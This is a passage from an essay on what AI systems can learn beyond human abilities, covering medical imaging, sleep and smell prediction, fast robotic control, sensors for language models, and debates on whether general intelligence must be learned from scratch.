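A doctor and a network looking at the same medical image have nearly the same evidence, so medical imaging offers better candidates for processing-limited skills. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on nearly 1.8 million images could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network gives the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

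The correct answers came from patients' records, so they didn't depend on what doctors could see in the images. In 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reported good results from a much smaller training set, and noted that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from these images.

A network could succeed at such a task without using the retina. If one clinic saw mostly women and its camera gave pictures a slight tint, the tint would predict sex. Testing the network on images from elsewhere helps to rule this out. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*,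 trained a network on 84,743 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another hospital, so clues like the tint can't explain most of its success. In eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, accuracy was only 69.4%, which suggests that the network relied partly on that area.

The type of image and the mix of patients matter too. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used images from a varied population of eye patients. Their networks reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

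Patients' self-reported race is a more troubling example. *Reading Race* (2021) found that standard networks could predict it from several kinds of medical image, including X-rays, although clinical experts could not. The researchers checked whether the networks were using differences in body build or disease, and tested them on data from other places. The networks could still predict race from cropped and noisy images. Race is partly a social category, so the networks must have been using physical or technical features that correlate with how people describe themselves. A diagnostic network could use the same features to treat Black patients' images differently, and radiologists reading those images would not be able to tell.

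Doctors cannot tell sex from a retinal photograph, but they have had no reason to practise, so people might still be able to learn the skill. The letter by Dieck and colleagues responded to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues on features of retinal photographs that people could use to determine sex. If such features exist, training might raise people above chance. Even so, the evidence makes it likely that a processing limit keeps people from matching the networks' accuracy. Proving this would require doctors who had studied many thousands of labelled photographs and stopped improving.

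### Illness in a night's sleep

A sleep laboratory records brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and muscle activity through the night. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, published in 2026, describes SleepFM, a network trained on over 585,000 hours of such recordings from about 65,000 people. In the first stage of training, called contrastive learning, the network learned without human labels to give similar internal descriptions to signals that belong together and different ones to signals that don't. The researchers then trained it to predict illness, using diagnoses that the patients received later.

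SleepFM predicted 130 conditions from one night of sleep, each with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is the proportion of patient pairs in which the person who fell ill sooner had the higher risk score, and guessing gives 0.5. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia, 0.81 for heart attacks and 0.78 for stroke. It also adapted well to data from a separate study that the researchers had left out of the first stage of training.

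Sleep and the risk of most diseases both change with age, so a network could score fairly well just by estimating a patient's age. Its improvement over a simple prediction from age and sex is therefore more informative than its C-index alone. Many people who spend a night in a sleep laboratory are there because a doctor suspects a disorder, so the results may not hold for the general population.

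The human comparison is weak because doctors do not normally use these recordings to predict dementia. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* explains that they often reduce a night's recording to one number, based on how often breathing stops or becomes shallow. The signals can all appear on a screen, so if people cannot make the predictions, they lack either the processing ability or the practice. No one could realistically match the network's practice, because the recordings cover about 73,000 nights at eight hours each, and a technician who studied one night an hour would need more than 35 years of full-time work. People might still learn part of the skill from a small, well-chosen sample, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas.

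### Smell

Machine smell is less advanced, partly because researchers have had little data. *SmellNet* (2025) and *New York Smells* (2025) present large new datasets. Researchers usually use an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that each react to many substances to different degrees. A neural network learns which combination of readings goes with which smell.

Earlier projects cited in these papers took their correct answers from different sources. One project used an electronic nose to look for defects in Colombian coffee that people detect by tasting it in "cup tests". A network trained on tasters' verdicts can become more consistent than any one taster, but it will miss whatever the tasters all miss. Another project's electronic nose identified beef inoculated with salmonella. The experimenters knew which meat was contaminated because they had added the bacteria themselves, so the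 network could in principle learn to detect contamination that nobody can smell.

Some of these skills are input-limited, like telling apart two lights that look identical. Researchers have made olfactory metamers, mixtures of different molecules that smell alike to people. A gas sensor that reacts differently to two such mixtures supplies information that the human nose does not. Conversely, a cheap sensor may confuse substances that people easily distinguish.

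### Control faster than human reactions

A table tennis ball can travel at over 20 metres a second, and players often have less than half a second between shots. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the company's robot, Ace, reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. At 20 metres a second, the ball moves 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time. It moves 4.6 metres in an elite player's, which is more than the length of the table, so people have to anticipate where the ball will go.

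*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot called Ace. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, to within about 3 millimetres. Three other devices follow the ball with moving mirrors and a type of camera that records only changes in brightness. The system uses these recordings to estimate the ball's spin 400 to 700 times a second.

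Ace learned its strokes by trial and error in a simulator. One network selected the movements using imperfect measurements like those from the real cameras. A second network, the critic, estimated how promising each movement was, using the ball's exact position and spin. Ace didn't need these exact values in real matches because it played them without the critic. The team could not simulate human opponents well enough to train Ace to win, so they rewarded particular kinds of return, such as those with heavy topspin.

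In April 2025 the table tennis robot Ace beat three of five elite amateurs and lost to both professionals it faced. In spring 2026 it beat eight of nine professionals, including the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, as Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*.

It is hard to say how much of Ace's success came from learning. Mukai and colleagues designed an eight-jointed robot because no commercial one was fast enough, and they fitted larger motors after studying its matches. Engineers also prepared Ace's serves in advance, starting from human tosses. In the 2025 matches, Ace won points mainly by returning the ball reliably rather than by hitting it harder, which suggests that its measurements and quick reactions mattered a lot. People can play table tennis, but they can't learn to measure spin hundreds of times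 a second and respond within 20 milliseconds. This is partly a limit of input and partly a limit of speed. Calling a particular shot impossible for people still requires caution. Nature Asia reports that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace play a shot he had thought impossible, and came to believe that humans could do it too.

A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that it has become electrically charged. Nobody could control this plasma by hand. Its instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains. Conventional control systems calculate the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correct it. The paper describes a network that converts the raw measurements directly into commands for the magnetic coils. The network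 learned in a simulator of DIII-D, an American tokamak, with no human operator to imitate.

Networks trained in this way also work on real machines. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used one to control plasma in the Swiss tokamak TCV. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 papers on a demonstration at DIII-D, control of the Chinese tokamak EAST, and controllers that can work with arbitrary subsets of a machine's magnetic sensors. Plasma control is input-limited for people because they can't feel the magnetic field, and even with a display they would be far too slow. But conventional controllers, which don't learn, are also faster than people, so beating humans at plasma control is no evidence of intelligence. The relevant comparison is with conventional controllers.

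### Attaching sensors to language models

All the systems described so far are specialists. A large language model has much broader abilities, so it is a better candidate for a general system that could learn to use a new sensor. It processes text as a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. To connect a sensor, engineers usually add an encoder, a network that condenses the readings into vectors, and a projector, which converts them into the form the language model accepts. They then train the combination on readings paired with captions, such as a few seconds of motion sensor data captioned "walking upstairs".

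This approach can cover many sensors. *Beyond Omni* (2026) presents UniSense, a single model for eight kinds of sensor used by robots. Its builders processed each kind of data separately and assembled a million training samples with captions and instructions. They trained the model to connect the signals with language, then trained specialised parts of the language model for different sensors. *Flash-Fusion* (2025) mentions one model adapted to 12 kinds of sensor and another, SensorLM, trained on 59.7 million hours (about 6,800 years) of captioned data from wearable devices.

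Training on captions brings back the problem of borrowed labels, because the model learns to apply human descriptions to signals and may miss a pattern that nobody has described. It may also describe things that the signal doesn't contain. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026), which presents one encoder for many sensor types, warns that researchers have hardly begun to analyse such errors systematically.

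A general system should also need fewer examples for each new sensor. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with 32, 128 and 512 examples, using a method that draws on training with other kinds of data to connect a new sensor's encoder to a language model. In one test, models wrote captions for motion-sensor data and were scored on how many words they shared with reference captions. With 32 examples the method scored 27.9, slightly below the 30.3 of a standard way of adapting the language model. It led by 39.8 to 37.4 with 128 examples, and by 41.1 to at most 36.9 with 512. But the motion encoder had already learned from motion data, so the examples only had to teach the model how to use the encoder's output.

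### Raw readings in the prompt

Engineers can skip the encoder by putting the sensor readings into the prompt as numbers. The model's parameters then stay fixed, so the model can learn about the sensor only while processing the prompt. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) surveys attempts to do this with data from wearable devices. It explains that sensor data is hard for language models to use directly because it is continuous and noisy and has no natural equivalent of words.

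Success with this method can also be misleading. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026), on recognising activities from motion sensors without training, points out that models may already have seen public test data in training, and that systems in this area may still use labelled reference data or retrieve similar examples. ZARA, for example, builds a written knowledge base from reference recordings and consults it to interpret new ones. Calculating extra statistics from the same sensor readings may make the readings easier to use, but by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about what the wearer was doing.

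Calling these sensors unfamiliar is also questionable, because smartphones contain accelerometers and a language model has probably processed many explanations of what their readings look like when someone walks. Recognising walking from such data is a real ability, but it is closer to applying textbook knowledge than to learning to use a new sense.

A language model can also answer questions about sensor data without interpreting the signal. In *Flash-Fusion*, the model chooses the table columns and calculations, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. This works only if someone has already turned the measurements into a labelled table.

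### Robots that gain a sensor

Adding a sensor to a trained robot can disrupt what the robot has already learned. *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) describes a common precaution, first used in image models. Engineers freeze the old network and attach the new input through connections whose strength starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then strengthens the new connections only as far as they reduce the model's errors.

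*Multisensory Continual Learning* (2026) starts with a robot model trained on data such as camera images and joint positions, then adds a force sensor. The training data for the new sensor is smaller than the original dataset and comes from new tasks. The model also trains on the original data, so that the robot keeps its old skills. It learns to predict future force readings as well as to act on current ones. Prediction is a promising way to learn unfamiliar sensors because the sensor's next readings are the correct answers. But people still collected the new dataset and decided when and how to retrain the robot.

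The robot model in *MuseVLA* (2026) can choose which sensor a task requires. For example, when told to pick up the bag with the ringing item inside, it has to use its acoustic sensor to find the right bag. On tasks that were not in its training, it succeeded in 32 of 48 trials if it had first been trained on synthetic data, and in 13 of 48 if it had not. These tasks combined familiar sensors with new objects and instructions, so they tested how flexibly the robot could use sensors it already knew rather than its ability to learn a new one.

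Other robots keep learning after deployment. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) finds that today's general robot models can often learn a task from a single demonstration followed by their own practice. Their broad earlier training makes this possible by giving them useful ways to interpret what they sense and a good idea of which movements to try. A robot with an unfamiliar sensor would lack the first advantage, at least for the new signal.

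### What still needs engineers

By late 2026, researchers had shown that one model can handle many kinds of sensor, that it can learn to use another without losing its earlier skills, and that a few hundred examples may be enough when a suitable encoder exists. In all these studies, people still decided how to format the signal, where the correct answers would come from and when to start training. The studies therefore support the claim that a general learner can learn from new sensors, but only with a lot of help from people.

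An AI agent that writes and runs programs might be able to do this work itself. It could inspect the readings, write an encoder, record labelled examples with a camera and train the encoder on them, as Zhao and colleagues did for radio. It is debatable whether the skill would belong to the agent or to a tool it had built, but human engineers would no longer be necessary. None of the studies above tested this. In a good test, researchers would give the agent a sensor with no published documentation or data, withhold what the sensor measures, and provide another sensor for checking guesses. They could then record how many examples the agent needed, how much help it asked for, and whether the skill still worked in a new room.

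## Whether general intelligence must be learned from scratch

Learning "from scratch" can mean at least four things, and even a child doesn't do all of them. This complicates one objection to calling the ultrasonic robot generally intelligent, which is that engineers prepared and labelled its examples, whereas a child supposedly works things out from scratch.

### Four meanings of "from scratch"

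Learning from scratch literally means starting with no built-in knowledge. Engineers use the phrase in roughly this sense when they train a network from random parameters, although they still choose the network's structure and training procedure.

Learning from scratch can also mean using no human-made data, such as text, labelled pictures or records of how people did the task. People who complain that language models read most of the internet often mean instead that a real learner should need no more data than a child gets. A psychologist might mean learning through a body over a childhood, by grasping things, falling over and asking questions.

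| Learner | No built-in knowledge | No human-made data | No more data than a child | A body and a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | Nearly, but it had the rules | Yes | No | No |
| Network trained on one child's video | Nearly | No | Yes | No |
| Large language model | Nearly | No | No | No |

Newborn babies already prefer to look at faces, and a language model with random parameters is closer to a blank slate than they are. Most of what children learn at school comes from what other people have recorded. The way humans learn therefore doesn't justify requiring a general intelligence to start from a blank slate or to learn without human-made data.

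### Machines taught like children

Alan Turing proposed a "child machine" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Engineers would build a simpler mind than an adult's and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Turing guessed that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", like a new notebook. If a child machine learned badly, its makers would change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

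Turing pointed out that if the child machine's teachers gave it only rewards and punishments, it could get at most one bit of information from each. A poem contains about one bit of information per letter, so the machine would need roughly a thousand yes-or-no verdicts to discover a poem of a thousand letters. Turing therefore wanted the teachers to give it instructions in a language too. He didn't think the machine needed a normal body, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education requires only two-way communication. But he also considered giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child.

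In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that a learner should start with much more. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises their view as being that a human-like learner starts with a grasp of how objects behave and how other minds work, and can build new ideas out of parts. One of their examples was a network that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score. It practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with practised for two. In *Frostbite*, a game about building an igloo by jumping between ice floes, the network scored less than a tenth of what the player did.

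That gap has since narrowed a lot. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero practised each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours, and its median score was 109% of a human player's. It made up for the limited practice with computation, learning to predict what would happen next in the game and using those predictions to plan. It did not start with the knowledge of objects and minds that Lake and colleagues had recommended.

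### The argument for the requirement

The best case for learning from scratch doesn't depend on children. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system shows intelligence by acquiring skills, not by having them.
2. A system trained on human records inherits skills that people acquired.
3. An inherited skill is evidence of the intelligence of whoever acquired it, not of whoever has it now.
4. So only by learning from its own experience can a system show general intelligence.

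Premise 1 explains why a pocket calculator doesn't seem intelligent, and the AI researcher François Chollet based a measure of intelligence on a similar idea. But the premise is plausible only if "acquiring" includes working something out on the spot. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. He could work out the answer to an unfamiliar question, even though he would soon forget it. A language model with fixed parameters may also be able to work things out on the spot.

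Premise 2 is partly right. Written records contain the results of people's skills, and training has to find parameters that produce similar results, so the network isn't simply copying a skill. Students who read a chemistry textbook also take over other people's discoveries, and we still say they have learned chemistry. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence is distinctive for its accurate social learning, which lets knowledge build up over generations. If Henrich is right, a machine that learned without any human records would be less like a person.

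Premise 3 is strongest when a test resembles something in the training data. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that exams designed for people don't show whether an AI is repeating its training data or learning flexibly. A good score on such an exam may therefore be weak evidence of flexible learning.

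But it doesn't follow that general intelligence must be learned from scratch, because a system can inherit thousands of skills and also be good at acquiring new ones. The inherited skills make its ability to learn harder to see, but they don't remove it. The premises support judging a system on tasks its training records don't cover, which researchers can do without banning human data from training.

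### Learning from experience instead of people

Another argument for learning from experience is practical and doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for their work on reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems can't become superhuman in many important areas by imitating people. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward.

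They object especially to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. A learner rewarded this way can't discover a strategy that the judge underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens after the action. For example, a reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from someone who eats the cake and says it tastes good, but not if it comes from an expert who has only read the recipe. An AI trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and could have found better explanations only by testing its ideas against the world.

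Silver and Sutton allow some use of human data. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by practising with software that checks proofs. AlphaProof started with human work and went beyond it, so their claim that human-centred agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" is too broad, though it may hold for systems that only imitate. Developers of leading language models now also train them on text first and then on problems whose answers a computer can check.

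The clearest evidence that a machine can do without human examples comes from Go. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters and learned only from games against itself:

1. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning.
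2. It chose a move that did well in the search, and continued in this way for both sides until the game ended.
3. Training then changed the network so that its first suggestions were closer to the results of the search, and its estimates were closer to the actual result of the game.
4. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle began again.

Let *z* be the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* the network's prediction of it. Let *π* be the probability that the search gave to each move and *p* the probability that the network gave it. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training reduced

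error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the moves. The program never needed a person to say which moves were good.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The older program had first learned from human games, but it also had a weaker design, so the score exaggerates the value of learning without human games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, along with human games and some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network of the same design only to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

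In Go, human examples were unnecessary and may have been a handicap. But AlphaGo Zero hardly learned like a child, because it played far more games than the roughly 66,000 a person would play at three a day for 60 years. It could also only play Go, so learning without human data is not enough for general intelligence, even if it turns out to be necessary. Self-play is also unusually easy in Go because the game has exact rules and a clear winner. When Silver's colleagues built AlphaStar for the more complicated video game *StarCraft II*, they first trained it to imitate human players.

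Both men have since founded companies to pursue these ideas. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned "superlearner" that will use no pre-training and no imitation. This is stricter than the 2025 essay, which welcomed some human data.

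Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In Sutton's design, OaK, the agent sets itself smaller problems and learns skills for solving them. It would explore as a baby does, with access only to its actions, observations and rewards. But Sutton said in a talk that nobody can build OaK yet, and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (in Chinese). Neither company appears to have released a system, so the best evidence for their approach still comes from games and mathematics.

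### Learning from as little as a child

A child might hear about 100 million words by around age twelve, though estimates vary a lot. Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), over 100,000 times as much.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. The child wore a head camera for about two hours a week from the age of 6 to 25 months. The team used 61 hours of this video (*EgoBabyVLM*, 2026), or about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. Like SleepFM in its first stage of training, the network used contrastive learning, here to match video frames with the words spoken at the same moment.

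The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures taken from the child's video. The network picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the pictures showed unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, its accuracy fell to about 35%. So a fairly simple learning method can connect some everyday words with what they refer to, without built-in knowledge of objects or minds. But the network learned from speech that people had already transcribed, whereas a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. Unlike the network, a baby can also point at things and see how adults react.

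Later studies used more video, but much larger systems helped prepare it. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children and used seven times as much transcribed data. The networks learned word meanings from each child's recordings, but the new transcripts came from speech-recognition software that had learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of audio. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used 138 of 478 hours of video, after another pretrained model had removed clips that didn't match what people were saying. The final networks trained on no more data than a child could experience, but preparing that data relied on models trained on far more.

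The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, sets similar limits for text. Its organisers want to find more efficient training methods and make experiments on language models more informative about people. The standard limits are 10 million and 100 million words. In 2026 the challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Models may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). A model under the 100-million-word limit can therefore process a billion words, including repeats.

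One of the tests, BLiMP, contains sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The overall winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, got about 86% of the pairs right after training on 100 million words and 81% after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. But GPT-BERT knows far less about the world than a ten-year-old child does. On EWoK, which tests basic physical and social knowledge, it scored only about 58% with the larger training set and 55% with the smaller one, where guessing gives 50%.

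A network can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but it learns little about what the words describe. A lack of sight, touch and conversation might explain the difference. However, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that training on dialogue wasn't enough to make a model communicate well, even with added reinforcement learning inspired by child development. The organisers of the 2024 BabyLM challenge also found that models trained with more computation tended to do better, so part of these models' ability to learn from few words comes from using more computation on each word.

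### What people inherit

These comparisons may be unfair to machines, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain. If evolution counts as earlier training, people have learned from much more data than the comparisons suggest.

The genome is too small to contain the results of such training the way a trained network does. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or less than 800 megabytes. Yudkowsky puts the number of connections in a human brain at a hundred trillion, about 16,000 for every bit. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each connection separately, as training sets each parameter. But they can supply rules for growing a brain and learning with it, and a short rule can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. A tendency to look at faces takes few bits to describe but gives a baby thousands of hours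 of useful examples.

Learning during a person's own life matters too. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 hours, but has already been awake for about 90,000. A comment on the forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that learning to drive is fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. Sceptics reply that an educated person also learns a new programming language from far less material than a trained AI model would need. That comparison is fairer because both learners have a broad education to build on, but the result depends on how the model learns. A language model can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but may need many more to learn the same task through changes to its parameters.

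In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about inheritance, that intelligence depends on many specialised subsystems. They are specialised for jobs inside the mind as well as for tasks in the world, much as the heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body. An animal without a heart stops working altogether rather than becoming slightly less efficient, and Yudkowsky thinks the mind is similar. He blames earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain all of intelligence.

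Eyes illustrate why everyone would share these subsystems. Suppose an eye needs five genes, each independently present in a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. Evolution can't build much on something so rare, so complicated organs have to become nearly universal in a species. By the same reasoning, all healthy people share a large amount of complicated mental machinery, and the differences between them are small in comparison.

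Yudkowsky rejects the blank slate. He thinks an AI needs the right parts, but it doesn't have to repeat human evolution or go through a human childhood. Evolution can't plan ahead, so our ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. In his view, engineers could plan all the subsystems together and start with a simple but complete mind, which could then help improve itself.

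Sutton takes nearly the opposite position on built-in knowledge. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten systems that contain their designers' ideas about a problem. Language models support his view, because training them on the single, simple task of predicting the next token has produced a wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky had warned that methods such as neural networks were generic without being general, and he expected designers to have to work out the subsystems in detail, but they have mostly not had to. However, researchers have found groups of units inside trained networks that do particular jobs, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that intelligence needs specialised parts, even though a network can develop them during training.

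### Whether it matters how an ability arose

If a machine can already do what a generally intelligent person can do, how it gained that ability may not matter. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent, meaning that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They add that current models do better than we require of individual people.

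Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that language models need too much data. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but that doesn't settle which of them is more intelligent. Anyone who accepts that intelligence shows in acquiring skills will say that the faster learner is more intelligent, at least for chess. The example therefore works only for people who already think that intelligence consists in what someone can do.

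In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the right outputs can't be enough to show intelligence. A large enough table could list a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With 30 symbols and messages of only 100 characters, the table would need 30¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁸, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says, rightly, that size doesn't affect the point of principle, but it does affect what we should believe about a real machine. A machine that fits in a building can't have stored every reply, so it has to work many of them out. Maudlin answers that language models are themselves unintelligent systems of a manageable size, but whether they are unintelligent is the question in dispute.

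His other point, that a machine's origin affects how much its behaviour proves, is better. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not in a shop full of convincing imitations. Good answers from an unaided person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know a lot about how people produce them, but the same answers are weaker evidence when they come from a machine trained on billions of human answers. This doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence, and better tests can make up for the weaker evidence, just as the shopper can cut the fruit open.

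The requirement for a body raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking's illness began when he was a young man, after a normal childhood, so the example doesn't show that someone could become intelligent without a body. Bakshi argues that general intelligence has evolutionary and developmental requirements that larger models can't meet. He admits that humans are the only example available, and tries to keep only the properties that any general intelligence would need. That is very hard to do, because people have bodies, childhoods, families and schools, and we can't tell from humans alone which of these are necessary.

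Learning like a child also has drawbacks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who rejects the idea of general intelligence, tells Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. A machine that learned exactly like a child might have the same weakness.

### When there is nobody to copy

A machine can start learning most human skills from what people have written or recorded, but not a skill that nobody has. No expert could mark elbows on the through-wall radio system's echo maps, so its builders got the elbow positions from a camera. A machine with a new sense therefore has to learn from measurements in practice, however "general intelligence" is defined.

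Measurements also avoid the ceiling that worries Silver and Sutton. Cutting open each part that the ultrasonic robot has judged shows whether it was right, without relying on any inspector's opinion. Because no inspector's records contain the skill, the robot's success is better evidence of learning than a high score on a school exam.

But human knowledge can help in learning a skill that no human has recorded. A robot with a language model could start out with the speed of sound in steel and use it to calculate a flaw's depth from the delay of an echo. It would still have to learn from experience how the echoes from real cracks differ from harmless ones, but it wouldn't be learning from scratch in any of the four senses.

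It would also have good reason to use this help. Silver and Sutton note that physical experience takes time, which limits how fast a system can learn from it. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. If cutting open and examining one part takes ten minutes, a million parts would take 19 years of continuous work. Simulating echoes would be much faster, but engineers would have to build the simulator from what people already know about sound and metal.

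## Whether the ability to learn is enough for generality

A robot that already knows the speed of sound in steel may still be an excellent learner, and some researchers think general intelligence is the ability to learn well. On their view, a machine that can do very little could be generally intelligent if it could learn to do a great deal. They disagree about which tasks it must be able to learn and how efficiently.

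### Definitions based on learning

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He argued that researchers should build "educable systems" rather than program a machine for each job. These systems would start with a limited set of abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach them to do any of thousands of jobs. Nilsson saw learning as the way to achieve generality, but he still measured generality by the jobs machines could do.

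François Chollet made learning itself the thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, which is simply the set of tasks under consideration. Efficiency depends on three other quantities. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its training examples show. Chollet measures all three relative to the information needed to write down a solution. Leaving out some weights, a system that reaches the required level of skill scores

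difficulty / (priors + experience)

for that task, and its intelligence is its average score over the scope. Suppose two systems learn to play a game equally well, and the difficulty is 0.6. If one had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, it scores 2. If the other had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, it scores 0.5. They have the same skill, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure, at least for this game.

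Goldfeder and colleagues consider their proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), closest to Chollet's. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Unlike Chollet, they don't want to test progress specifically against human intelligence, because systems that improve through self-play or large-scale search can overtake people without imitating them.

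Whether a system learns quickly depends on how speed is measured. AlphaGo Zero learned in little time but needed many games. A learner's average speed also depends on which tasks it has to learn, so the measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose needs a list of tasks. They criticize performance-based definitions for a similar reason, that these require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

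SAI is also a demanding standard for a proposal that favours specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues think the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, yet an SAI must be able to learn either job.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious definition covers every task that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' writing on the subject and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning and planning as possible causes of this ability, and add that capacities humans don't have might also contribute to it.

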